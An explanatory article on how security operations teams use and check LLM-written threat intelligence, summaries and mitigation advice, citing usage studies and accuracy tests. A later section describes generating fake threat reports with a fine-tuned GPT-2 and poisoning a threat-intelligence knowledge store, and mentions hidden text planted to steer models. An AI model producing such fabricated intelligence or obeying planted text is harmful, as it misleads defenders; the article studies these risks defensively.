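# Relying on AI-generated threat intelligence and mitigation advice in security operations

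## How security analysts use AI-written intelligence and advice

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Its analysts use threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit, to decide what to defend and how. People used to write nearly all of this intelligence, along with case notes and recommended fixes. Since about 2023, a growing part of this material has come from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, code or queries from a prompt and any documents supplied with it. Some analysts type questions into a general chatbot, while others use products in which a model assesses the alert and proposes a response before anyone opens the case.

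Both arrangements can save time, but they can also lead an analyst to close the alert on a real intrusion or cut off a system the business needs. A wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. How much a SOC can safely rely on this output depends on its purpose and on who checks it before it takes effect.

### One alert, from detection to report

A security analyst's work often begins with an alert from endpoint detection and response software (EDR), which records what programs do on each machine. For example, someone in the finance department opens a Word document, and Word then starts PowerShell, the command-line tool built into Windows, with a long scrambled command. The EDR software matches the event to a rule and raises an alert. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners for the training organisation SANS. Of the respondents, 86%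 named endpoint alerts as a trigger for a response, 77% named reports from users, and 63% named evidence that analysts found by actively hunting for threats.

The alert joins a queue, where a front-line (Tier 1) analyst triages it by deciding whether to close it, investigate it or escalate it to a more senior colleague. Many alerts are false positives, harmless events that look like attacks. IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports on a survey of 250 professionals commissioned by Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs. It found that 74% of organisations receive more than 50 alerts a day, that an investigation takes about 75 minutes on average, and that respondents left 28% of their alerts uninvestigated. Fully investigating 50 alerts a day would take more than 60 hours of work each day.

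An LLM first helps when our analyst can't read the scrambled command. The analyst pastes it in and gets an explanation that the command downloads a file from an unfamiliar domain and sets that file to run at every login.

The analyst then checks whether other machines contacted the same domain by searching the SIEM (security information and event management) platform, which collects logs from laptops, firewalls, email and identity systems. A SIEM usually has its own query language, and an LLM can turn a plain question into a query. The domain is also an indicator of compromise, a technical trace of an attack, like an IP address or a file hash. If it appears in a published report on a criminal group, an LLM can condense twenty pages of that report into a paragraph, including any software weaknesses the group exploits and their public identifiers, or CVEs. At the end of this stage, somebody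 has to decide whether the event was an attack, and some products now offer a verdict on that too.

If it was an attack, the team contains it by isolating the laptop from the network, disabling the user's account and blocking the domain. Many SOCs run such steps through SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which follows a playbook, a written or automated sequence of response steps for one kind of incident. A person wrote the playbook in advance and ideally tested it. An LLM can recommend steps that appear in no playbook, such as a new policy that stops Word from starting PowerShell anywhere in the company. Recommendations like this, including blocks, patches, isolations and access policies, are called mitigation advice.

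Finally, the analyst writes up the incident for managers or a client, using an LLM to draft or polish the text. The write-up may serve as intelligence for whoever handles the next similar alert, so a mistake in it can affect later cases.

### Descriptions, verdicts and instructions

Along this route the analyst has received a description, a verdict and an instruction, and they go wrong in different ways.

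A description tells the analyst what something is or does. It fails when a detail is wrong or missing. For example, an explanation of a command might mention that it downloads a file but omit that it makes the file run at every login. A sceptical analyst with enough time and skill can check the explanation against the command. Summaries of threat reports are also descriptions, and search queries count too, though less obviously. A query runs on a live system but doesn't change it, and a faulty query returns incomplete results that look complete.

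A verdict classifies an event as malicious or benign. The command alone is often not enough to decide, because an attacker and an administrator may run the same line of PowerShell. Telling them apart requires knowing something about the company, such as whether it was rolling out software that week, and the model may not have been given that information. A false negative is also worse than a false positive. An analyst who investigates a false positive loses an hour but discovers the error, whereas an analyst who treats an attack as harmless closes the ticket, and nobody has a reason to reopen it.

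An instruction can be wrong even when the description and verdict behind it are right, because following it can affect more than the threat. For example, if a malicious file was hosted on a commercial file-sharing service that the payroll team also uses, blocking the domain stops both the attacker and the payroll run. An analyst can't catch this by rereading the advice and needs to know what else depends on the domain.

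In practice one answer often contains all of these, which complicates any attempt to count what analysts use LLMs for.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

An unusually detailed record of such use comes from eSentire, a firm that monitors other companies' systems around the clock. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyses 3,090 queries that 45 eSentire analysts sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 between 18 May 2023 and 7 March 2024. The analysts worked in Ireland and Canada, according to CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the trial data. They volunteered after an announcement on the company's chat system. Twenty-four held the front-line grade. Apart from three interns, all the analysts had three to five years of experience.

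Three researchers coded the queries by wording, subject and the task behind them. Their agreement on a shared sample was good, with a Fleiss' kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.90 for wording, 0.82 for subject and 0.79 for task. They then divided up the remaining queries and checked one another's work.

Analysts asked most often about commands (31% of queries), typically in the form "what does [x] do". Another 22% of queries were requests to write or edit text, such as improving an incident description or correcting grammar, and 11% concerned code, scripts and regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Analysts asked a single question in 41% of interactions, and three quarters of the 532 longer conversations had only two or three queries. Traffic grew from fewer than 10 queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than 30 in early 2024. Use varied widely between analysts,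 with one sending about 600 queries and 34 of the 45 falling into the low-use group. The ten most common tasks stayed in the same order when the researchers excluded the heaviest users.

About 4% of queries in the trial asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious", which is probably the trial's most cited figure. Among queries about commands, the share was 3%, all from seven people. Singh and colleagues infer that analysts prefer evidence to recommendations and want to decide for themselves. They advise designers to show log excerpts and command traces by default instead of labels.

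That may be right, but the study's set-up also discouraged analysts from asking for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to the internet or to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from pasting in confidential data. A verdict from a model that can't see the client's network is of little use, and an analyst with several years' experience would know not to ask for one. The 4% also covers only what analysts requested. The researchers found that GPT-4's replies about commands often pointed out suspicious behaviour, and that many set out risks and recommended follow-up steps, so an analyst who asked for a description could also get a verdict and an instruction.

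The logs also do not show whether the help was any good. Singh and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy, and they had no data on triage speed or false positives. They noted in passing that one analyst stopped using the tool after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it after apparent errors. Some of the use may have been curiosity about a new tool.

These findings come from early use of an old model at a single firm. They are good evidence of which everyday questions analysts ask a chatbot, but weak evidence of what analysts delegate to products that can read security logs directly. CSIRO plans a follow-up using two years of data, with analysts' own accounts alongside the chat logs.

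### From chatbots to agents

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied what practitioners tell one another online by coding 892 posts from three cybersecurity forums on Reddit, dated from December 2022 to 2025. Of the 325 posts that described a use of AI, 139 concerned triage and incident response, 88 scripts and search queries, 84 reports and documentation, 54 threat analysis, and 53 general knowledge questions.

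Alert handling tops the list, which is very different from eSentire's results, but much of the discussion is about what the tools could do. In posts about uses that people had adopted, scripting and queries accounted for 28%, reporting for 26%, and triage and response for only 18%. Among posts that named a tool, 51 of the 57 on scripting mentioned a general-purpose one such as ChatGPT, while 44 of the 74 on triage and response mentioned a product built for security.

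The posters vary widely in how much they delegate to AI. Many give a model some logs or a timeline and ask for ideas, but do the thinking themselves. Some have built pipelines in which the model reads each alert first and proposes an explanation, which a person then approves or rejects. One team lets the model handle noisy, low-impact alerts and sees only the outliers. Five posts describe systems that act with minimal human involvement. In one, a self-described security chief uses software that ranks incidents by severity and then isolates machines, runs scans or disables accounts on its own.

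The industry calls such software an agent: an LLM that chooses its next step, queries other tools and acts on the results without a person typing a prompt each time. Nath and colleagues report that posts describing active use of LLM tools rose from 27% of adoption posts (November 2023 to September 2024) to 58% (October 2024 to August 2025). I would put more weight on the direction than on the size of that rise,

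 because the earlier figure rests on 7 posts out of 26, and the share in the first eleven months, 12 out of 35, was higher. Nobody could verify the posters' jobs either, and Reddit users probably follow new technology more closely than the average analyst does.

Surveys from 2026 give more recent figures, mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Strike48, which sells agents for SOCs, covers 100 security leaders in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* describes the company's second survey, of 534 leaders. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports on a survey by Dropzone AI, another vendor. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports on research by Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company.

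| Source | Date (2026) | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowley | June | 79% | Any use of AI or machine-learning tools |
| Crowley | June | 36% | AI as a defined part of SOC work |
| Strike48 | May | 36% | Agents in production for a single use case |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Second half | 74% | Agents deployed in the SOC |
| IT-Online | August | 40% | AI in day-to-day SOC workflows |
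| Palmer | October | 25% | Security teams that have actively deployed AI |
| Kelly | November | 39% | AI in full production |

The estimates vary mostly because the surveys define AI use differently. The 79% includes older machine-learning tools that don't write text. Strike48's two surveys are poor evidence of how fast SOCs changed within a few months, because the apparent doubling between them compares different samples and differently worded measures. A fair estimate of organised use seems to be between a quarter and two fifths, with a good deal of informal use on top. In Crowley's survey, 43% of respondents use AI tools that have no defined place in the SOC's work, often individually and without consistent validation.

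Kelly reports that 39% of Dropzone's respondents use AI for autonomous investigations. Judging by practitioners' accounts on Reddit, this means the software collects related events by itself and produces a finished account of what happened, with a suggested next step. Permission to act is less common. In Strike48's second survey, 30% of teams said they allow agents high or full autonomy and 23% let them act within set boundaries, while 47% have people carry out the actions or approve them beforehand. How much freedom agents should have is still disputed.

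### Automation bias

Analysts still have to decide whether to believe AI-written intelligence and advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss what the system did not flag.

Following wrong advice is an error of commission. In the finance laptop example, the assistant labels the PowerShell command a routine software update. The analyst can see that a Word document launched the command, which is not how software updates are delivered, but closes the alert anyway.

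An analyst makes an error of omission by missing a problem the system did not flag. Here the assistant correctly identifies the laptop as infected, but it searches only the past 24 hours and misses a second machine that contacted the same domain three days ago. The analyst isolates only the laptop because the summary doesn't mention the other machine.

Over-reliance is a broader term for accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy justifies. To measure it, researchers need to know when the system was wrong and what the analyst did next, and neither the eSentire logs nor the adoption surveys record that. Crowley reasonably warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge", but the survey did not test how often analysts accept such output. Interviews, such as those in a study of 25 practitioners, are a better way to learn analysts' reasons.

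As analysts move from chatbots to agents, omissions probably become a harder problem than wrong explanations. Analysts at eSentire already had the command on screen when they asked about it, so they could check the explanation against the original. When an agent reads the queue first and passes on only the outliers, analysts never see the other alerts and can't check whether the agent was right to leave them out.

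## Checking an AI-written threat report for errors and omissions

A summary of a threat report is easier to check than a filtered alert queue because the original is still available. Few people will open it, though, since the summary was meant to save them from reading the full report. SANS found in its 2026 survey that 45% of organisations use AI in their threat intelligence programmes, mainly to summarise data and write reports. Whoever checks this output needs to know which errors to expect and which parts of the original to reread.

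### How AI-written reports go wrong

Suppose the domain from the finance laptop appears in a long report on a criminal group, and an analyst asks an LLM for a summary. The best-known risk is that the model invents something. Kramer, Rosique and colleagues at Google had analysts review AI-written incident summaries for *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025). One summary included a claim, absent from the incident record, that a project's owner was working to improve security.

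An omission is harder to notice because the remaining text can all be accurate. Another Google summary described a leaked access key but left out that investigators had found no evidence that anyone had used it. Without that fact, a reader may start hunting for an intruder instead of just replacing the key.

A model can also attach a real fact to the wrong thing. One of the Google summaries gave an incident's internal codename as the name of the malware. In threat reports, a damaging error of this kind is linking a vulnerability to a group that never exploited it, just because the report mentions both.

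Some problems are visible only across several answers. A model that is given the same report twice may list different vulnerabilities each time, leaving the patching team with two worklists. It may also give the same high confidence rating to right and wrong answers, so the ratings don't help in deciding what to check.

### Extracting facts from 350 full reports

*Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) measures several of these errors on 350 real reports, which came with hand-checked answers. The reports cover campaigns from 2008 to 2020 by 86 advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are organised and often state-backed groups that pursue a target over a long period. The reports average 3,009 words, and the longest has 21,569.

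The table gives the range of results across three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2). Each model had to name the group, the campaign (the group plus the start date), the CVEs the group exploited and its attack vectors (how it got in, such as through an email attachment). Recall is the share of the true items that a model finds, and precision is the share of the items it reports that are true. "Zero-shot" means that the models got instructions but no worked examples.

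| Item | Zero-shot precision | Zero-shot recall | Recall with examples | Recall after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.72–0.77 | 0.72–0.77 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Group name | 0.87–0.89 | 0.87–0.89 | 0.82–0.84 | 0.68–0.80 |
| CVEs | 0.67–0.72 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.63–0.69 |
| Attack vectors | 0.53–0.68 | 0.74–0.83 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.65–0.84 |

Each report has one correct group and one correct campaign, so a wrong name counts as both a miss and a false entry, which makes precision equal to recall.

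With the best zero-shot result, a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.72, a model given a set of reports with 100 true CVEs would find 90 of them and miss 10. Those 90 would make up 72% of its list, so the list would have 90 ÷ 0.72 = 125 entries, 35 of them false. A team that patched straight from the list would spend more than a quarter of its effort on vulnerabilities the attackers hadn't used in these campaigns, and nothing on the list would point it to the 10 that were missing.

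### Why full reports are harder than paragraphs

Earlier studies reported higher precision because they used very short inputs. Mezzi and colleagues list three such studies, with inputs of 18 to 106 words and precision between 0.83 and 0.89, compared with an average of 0.76 in their own tests on full reports.

They suggest that the extra text in a real report misleads the model. A short test passage often contains little besides the answer, but a report on one campaign also describes the group's past attacks, other groups that use the same methods, and vulnerabilities that weren't used in this campaign. In a full report, deciding whether a CVE number belongs to this event is harder than finding it. Sometimes the text is ambiguous even for people. For example, one report on a group called APT37 has passages that, out of context, support either a phishing link or an unknown attack vector.

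Comparing the studies can't isolate the effect of length, because they used different documents and tasks. Mezzi and colleagues show one case where a model made no errors on a paragraph but did make errors on the whole report. They didn't cut all 350 reports to different lengths and compare the scores.

Two common ways of improving a model often did not help. Few-shot prompting, which adds a handful of solved examples to the instructions, raised CVE precision by 0.06 to 0.07 for all three models, but recall for group names fell by 0.03 to 0.07. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on solved cases, cut CVE recall to between 0.63 and 0.69. The exception was Gemini on attack vectors, where precision rose from 0.68 to 0.89 and recall from 0.74 to 0.84.

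Mezzi and colleagues did not establish why. Plausibly, a solved example shows the model the form of a good answer but not which names matter in the next report, which has different groups and background material. Attack vectors come from a short fixed list, so each one appears many times in the roughly 245 training reports, which may be why fine-tuning could help there.

The smaller changes also call for some caution, because the held-out test set had only about 105 reports, so a shift of 0.07 in group names amounts to seven reports. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Mistral have identical scores to two decimal places in all four categories, which is strange for two different models. I would put little weight on the exact fine-tuning figures until someone reproduces them.

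### Newer models on the same reports

The models in that test are now at least two generations old. In *From Unreliable to Usable*, Qian (2026) repeated the task on the same collection with two cheap recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, and used OpenAI's flagship-tier GPT-6.1-Sol as a control. CVE recall was between 0.86 and 0.90, about the same as in 2024. The models still miss roughly one exploited vulnerability in ten, and using the more expensive model hardly changed that.

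The CVE precision of 0.06 to 0.07 isn't comparable with the earlier 0.67 to 0.72, because Qian checked every CVE a model returned against a short list of the main ones in each campaign. GLM-5.3-Flash returned an average of 15 CVEs per report, while the reference answers had at most two.

Qian had two LLMs from other vendors classify a sample of 360 of those extra entries, and weighted the results to represent the full set. About 66% were background mentions, meaning real names from the report that had nothing to do with the incident. Another 20% belonged to the incident but were missing from the reference answers. Only 1.2% had no support in the text. Some of the 35 "false" entries in the calculation above may therefore be true.

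This is a preprint by a single author, and no human checked the classifications independently. The two LLM annotators agreed reasonably well on whether an item belonged to the incident, with a kappa of 0.68, or 0.79 without the borderline cases. Background mentions were also the largest group of errors (51%) in a second collection of reports from 2022 to 2025. The pattern fits Mezzi and colleagues' explanation of their own results, which makes it more believable.

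LLMs report too few technical traces, or indicators, when a malware report contains a long list of them. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026), a research review with its own experiments, compared three LLMs with simple pattern-matching rules on malware reports that had about 33 labelled indicators each. The rules recovered every indicator but added many harmless values. The LLMs returned only about 10 values per report, of which 51% to 78% were correct, so they found roughly a sixth to a quarter of the indicators. They tended to pick values that looked malicious and skip mundane ones, such as a file the malware had modified in a legitimate program's folder. Many of the indicators were near-duplicates, so the shortfall is less serious than it sounds. For a complete block list, though, it is safer to extract the indicators with rules and use the LLM to sort them.

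### Repetition and stated confidence

Mezzi and colleagues gave each model the same input ten times, with settings that minimise randomness. Their confidence intervals for extraction scores were at most 0.02 wide. That is a small variation in average scores, though the researchers call the models inconsistent.

The averages could hide larger differences between runs. A model that misses only CVE A on Monday and only CVE B on Tuesday has the same recall on both days, but a team working from Monday's list leaves A unpatched. The intervals also describe the average of ten runs, which varies less than a single run does, and ordinary chatbots usually run with more randomness than the models in these tests.

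The models' answers varied more and were far worse when they had no report to read and had to profile a group from its name and a short description. They identified between 6% and 17% of the CVEs a group had exploited, and at best about one in five of the CVEs they named was right. An analyst who wants to know which vulnerabilities a group uses should always give the model a document to read.

Stated confidence would still be valuable if it were well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

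ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − confidence|

Mezzi and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, where zero is perfect. They could only use the probabilities from GPT-4o, which had an ECE of 0.28 on CVEs, meaning its confidence was off by 28 percentage points on average. With few-shot examples, its ECE rose to 0.35, even though its answers improved.

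The 2026 models state their confidence in words and do worse on Qian's strict scoring, with average confidence above 80% and accuracy between 5% and 32%. Qian got a better signal by sampling five answers per passage and ranking each item by how often it appeared. For DeepSeek's group names, precision was 0.32 overall and 0.50 among the top 30% of the ranking. That is good enough for choosing what to check first, but half of these top-ranked names were still wrong according to the reference list, and a model can misread a background paragraph the same way all five times.

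### Errors in written summaries

The extraction tests suggest that models rarely invent a CVE or a threat group when given the report, but they invent more when writing prose. Kramer and colleagues recruited 18 Google security analysts and chose 50 closed incidents, ten each from cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarized each case from the investigators' notes, and analysts compared its summary with one a colleague had written at the time, without being told which was which.

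The analysts preferred the human version in 61% of 211 comparisons. They cited missing details in the AI summary in 35% of all comparisons and 62% of those involving malware. They cited inaccuracies in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons, but found factual errors in the human version in only 4%. Many of the AI inaccuracies concerned who did what and how things ended. One summary implied that security software had blocked malware before it ran, when its first stage had already run.

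The instructions probably caused some of the omissions. They asked for two or three sentences that a junior colleague could follow, without technical words, code or dates, which would lead any author to leave things out. In 41% of comparisons, however, analysts said the AI summary included useful details that the human version lacked, such as how the attacker got in.

Results were much better when a person edited the draft. Analysts corrected 75 AI drafts, changing a median of 27% of the text. At least minor factual corrections were needed in 59% of the drafts. Two analysts who hadn't taken part earlier then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the human summary in 11%, and rated the rest about equal.

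That is an argument for using AI drafts, but it doesn't prove that the draft caused the improvement. The original authors wrote during live incidents and may have been in a hurry, while the editors were taking part in a paid study. Kramer and colleagues also had analysts write summaries from scratch, which would have been a fairer comparison, but the final judges didn't see those. The judges also didn't count how many errors survived the editing. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance in a sample this small.

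### Three ways models misread threat intelligence

In *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to trace such failures to the material the models were reading. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and several built for security work, on tasks from interpreting logs to recommending patches, and sorted the failures into 15 subtypes under three mechanisms.

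A model makes a spurious correlation when it treats things as related because they appear together. Microsoft's monthly security bulletins list many CVEs for one product. When a threat report cited one of these CVEs, the Windows flaw known as PrintNightmare, GPT-5 concluded that attackers had exploited all the CVEs in the bulletin in the same campaign. This is also a background-mention error, because the bulletin was only background.

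Contradictory knowledge means the sources disagree or have gone out of date. After the 2021 "Hafnium" attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers, some advisories claimed that patching fully solved the problem. Others warned that attackers had left web shells, small programs that let them back in even after the patch. A system using the Qwen model relied on the first group and wrongly treated patching as sufficient. A summary based on that error could lead a team to patch the server while the intruder still has access.

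The third mechanism, constrained generalisation, affects the analysis of threats unlike those in the training data. The model underestimated the damage from the 2023 attack on the file-transfer product MOVEit because it based its estimate on typical ransomware cases with a single victim. The MOVEit attack spread through suppliers, and its victims included the payroll company Zellis and the BBC.

Human annotators found conflicting reports in 22% of cases, outdated information in 14%, non-causal details treated as evidence in 16%, and unfamiliar attack patterns in 23%. The simple co-mention error from the PrintNightmare case accounted for 4%. The percentages overlap because one case can have several failures. They also depend on how Meng and colleagues identified a failure. For many tasks, the researchers scored how similar the model's text was to a reference text, and people inspected less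 than 1.5% of the cases at that stage.

Some remedies change what the model reads by putting sources in date order, labeling who claims what and removing names that a document mentions only in passing. These changes cut failures from outdated information from 17.5% to 4.3% among general-purpose models. Other remedies change how the model answers, for instance by requiring a quotation for every link between a group and a tool. These worked better against spurious correlations. Using both kinds together reduced failures from conflicting reports to around 4%. Unfamiliar attacks still caused failures in 8% of cases for general-purpose models and 11% for security models, because better sorting of old sources can't supply information that nobody has published yet.

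An analyst can check a report without special software by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the victim's industry, and asking the model again. If the model now names a different group, its first answer rested on the industry and not on what the attackers did. Meng and colleagues automated this check, and GPT-5's accuracy at linking evidence to the right CVE rose from 65.2% to 69.4%. The hard part is choosing a detail that is irrelevant. Dates often matter, for example, because a newer advisory may overturn an older one.

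### What benchmark scores leave out

A buyer who asks how well a product reads threat reports may get a benchmark score. *CyberSOCEval* (2025) is one of the more realistic benchmarks, with questions on malware behaviour and on threat reports. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), the threat-report questions are multiple choice, use images of full pages, and can have several correct options. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the model picks every correct option and no others. The Jaccard score divides the number of correct options chosen by the number of options that are either correct or chosen. If A and C are right and the model picks A, C and D, it gets 0 for exact match and 2/3 for Jaccard.

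Either score can reveal a misreading, but the question already lists the candidate facts. In real work, the analyst has no list that includes the fact the summary omitted.

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks drawn from the daily work of Microsoft's threat intelligence analysts. It includes 488 articles that a model must accept or reject, and 412 for which it must write an account of the attacker and the cause. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, caught most of the relevant articles but accepted too many irrelevant ones. They explained an incident's root cause fairly well but struggled to match events to the right entries in MITRE ATT&CK, the standard catalogue of attack techniques. These are older models, so their scores are weak evidence of how current products perform.

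In a pilot test by Chen and colleagues, a common automatic measure of summary quality, which counts overlapping words, scored a sparse summary higher than a detailed one that analysts preferred. Such scores can therefore mislead people comparing products.

### Hunting queries written from a report

Analysts also use threat reports in threat hunting, which means searching logs for traces of attacks that no alert has caught. An LLM can turn a report into a search query, for example in KQL, the query language of Microsoft's security products, but if it misreads the report, the query will be wrong too.

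A correctly formatted threat report can still have missing or incorrect data. *Trust But Verify* (Peterson, 2025), a SANS paper, tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and ChatGPT-4o on converting 200 indicators into STIX, a standard format for sharing threat data. Every output was valid STIX, but both models dropped or altered some of the indicators, especially file hashes. A search for a hash with one wrong character finds nothing, even on an infected network.

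Several other mistakes give the same empty result. The report may list MD5 hashes while the query searches a field that holds SHA-256 hashes. The campaign may have started in March while the query covers only the past 30 days. The company may not collect the relevant log.

A hunting query is therefore worth testing on something it should find. The analyst can replace the attacker's domain with one that a test machine visited an hour ago, leave the rest of the query unchanged and run it. If the visit doesn't appear, the query or the logging is broken. For SANS, West (2026) set out to validate AI-written queries by testing them in Microsoft's and CrowdStrike's security platforms, using ten recent threat reports. Even a working query covers only what the model took from the report, so the analyst also needs to compare the list of indicators with the original.

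### A procedure for checking claims

A report of 3,009 words takes about a quarter of an hour to read. If a team is about to apply an emergency patch or take a server offline because of a single report, the simplest check is to read the original in full. The steps below are for longer documents, or for days when there are too many to read.

The first step is to split the summary into claims that could each be wrong on their own. "The group used phishing attachments to exploit a Word flaw at banks" contains at least three: the method of entry, the vulnerability and the target.

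The next step is to rank the claims by what the team would do if it believed them. For example, a summary might contain four claims about the group behind the finance laptop's domain: it emails attachments to accountants, it exploits a flaw in the company's VPN gateway, it probably has ties to an older gang, and the vendor's patch removes the threat.

| Claim | What the team would do | What to look for in the original |
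|---|---|---|
| The patch removes the threat | Patch and close the case | Warnings that attackers keep access after patching |
| The group exploits the VPN flaw | Patch the gateway tonight | A statement that this group used it in this campaign |
| Accountants receive attachments | Tighten email filtering | Other ways in that the summary skipped |
| The group has ties to an older gang | Nothing for now | Nothing, unless the claim goes into a client report |

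The first claim to check is the one that would lead the team to close the case, because an error there could leave the attackers with access. If errors in two claims would have similar consequences, an analyst can ask the model about each claim several times and start with the one for which the answer changes. A claim that stays the same still needs checking if the team will act on it.

The next step is to trace each claim to a passage in the original and to search for the exact words of any quotation the model supplied. Qian checked whether the evidence that models cited appeared in the text they were given, and under a strict matching rule, at most 40% of items did. Some of the mismatches were harmless, because the models used catalogue names for techniques that the reports described in ordinary language.

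Finding a name in the original report doesn't confirm the entry, since most false entries in Qian's test were real names from the wrong part of the report. An analyst should also read the surrounding paragraphs and section heading to see whether the passage concerns this group and this campaign. The analyst should note the passage's date and, if a newer advisory disagrees, record both. It takes a separate check to establish whether the original is reliable or someone planted false material in it.

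The next step is to look up the identifiers. The US National Vulnerability Database lists the affected products and versions for each CVE, the vendor's bulletin gives the right patch, and MITRE's site explains each ATT&CK technique number. Looking them up catches a mistyped digit, or an urgent warning about software the company doesn't own, but it can't confirm that the group exploited the flaw. The other flaws listed with PrintNightmare in the Microsoft bulletin would all have passed this check. It is better to copy hashes and addresses from the original and have software compare them with the summary's, because people are bad at spotting one changed character in 32.

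The last step is to search the original for what the summary left out. It's the easiest step to skip because every claim in the summary has already been verified. An analyst can use pattern matching to extract every CVE number, IP address, domain and hash from the original, then compare that list with the summary's. Most of the items missing from the summary will be background, but any CVE for a product the company runs is worth checking.

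Pattern matching won't find a missing attack vector or caveat. To catch these, an analyst can write down a few questions before opening the report, such as how the attackers got in, how they stayed in, which versions are safe and what the patch doesn't fix. The analyst can then look for the answers in the sections on initial access and remediation, and search for phrases like "no evidence", "except" and "does not". Leaving out one of these phrases can reverse the advice. In the Exchange case, the missing line would have been the warning that web shells survive the patch.

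## Checking whether the sources behind a report can be trusted

Comparing a summary with the original report can confirm that the summary is faithful, but the report itself may be false. An attacker may have published it to mislead defenders, or hidden text in a log or email to steer the model that reads it. A claim can also look better supported than it is when several reports copy it and a summary presents each copy as a separate source.

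### Fabricated threat intelligence

Much threat intelligence comes from public blogs, news sites and social media, where anyone can publish, and many companies collect it automatically. An attacker could post a false report that blames another group, or one that names the wrong vulnerability so that defenders patch the wrong system.

In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models*, Ranade, Piplai and colleagues (2021) tested whether professionals would notice fake threat intelligence. They further trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on 1,000 security news articles, 16,000 vulnerability records and 500 reports on organised attack groups. They then gave it the first sentence of each of 56 genuine texts and had it write the rest. One of the generated texts misidentified APT41, a Chinese state-sponsored group, as Russian.

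Ten security professionals, with 15 years of experience on average, each labelled 28 genuine and 28 generated texts as true or fake. They couldn't look anything up.

| Text | Labelled true | Labelled fake |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 206 | 74 |
| Generated | 220 | 60 |

The participants accepted 79% of the generated texts and 74% of the genuine ones. They got 266 of 560 labels right, or 47.5%, which is slightly worse than guessing. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, but the counts don't support it.)

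Participants accepted about three quarters of everything they read, so the result may partly reflect a habit of believing plausible text. The experiment is good evidence that reading a report closely won't reveal a fake, but weak evidence about how many fakes would get past an analyst who can use a search engine. The fakes that participants caught tended to contain more language errors, which newer models make far less often.

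Ranade and colleagues also demonstrated data poisoning, which means planting false material in the data that a system learns from or consults. They took a generated text about the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers hid malicious code in a software update, and fed it to a program that stores threat intelligence as linked facts. When they searched for campaigns that relied on getting users to click an icon, the program returned SolarWinds. An analyst who sees that answer months later may not know that it came from a fake text.

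A later study, *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* (Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec, 2025), had much the same result with people. Ten professionals and 11 cybersecurity students averaged 49.95% accuracy in telling 50 genuine passages from 50 generated ones. The test was hard because the researchers had picked their model's most realistic output. Among the LLMs tested on the same passages, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85%, but GPT-4o scored only 52%.

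The researchers' own detector flagged all 50 generated passages, but also 16 of the 50 genuine ones. At those error rates, if one in 100 incoming reports were fabricated, the detector would flag it along with about 32 genuine ones.

Even a better detector of AI-written text wouldn't show whether a report is true. Many honest organisations now draft their reports with AI, and people can still write false reports without it.

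### False vulnerability reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, have received many false AI-written security reports. From 2019 they ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that more than 15% of submissions in earlier years were real vulnerabilities, but that the share fell below 5% in 2025. He blamed "AI slop" as well as weaker reports from people who had probably believed a chatbot.

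Three or four people spent between half an hour and three hours each on every report to curl, so one false report could take 1.5 to 12 hours of work. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026. curl was unusual, since comparable projects such as Ruby and Rails had seen no meaningful rise in the number of reports.

The situation changed within weeks. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April slop was no longer a problem and the share of reports that were confirmed was back to 15–16%, even though almost every report now involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Removing the reward probably deterred people who were guessing for money, but the AI tools had also improved, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

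Signs of AI writing were therefore a useful warning at curl in 2025 but almost useless a year later. The maintainers still had to test each claim against the code. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) goes through 45 findings from a later AI scan. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and considered 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

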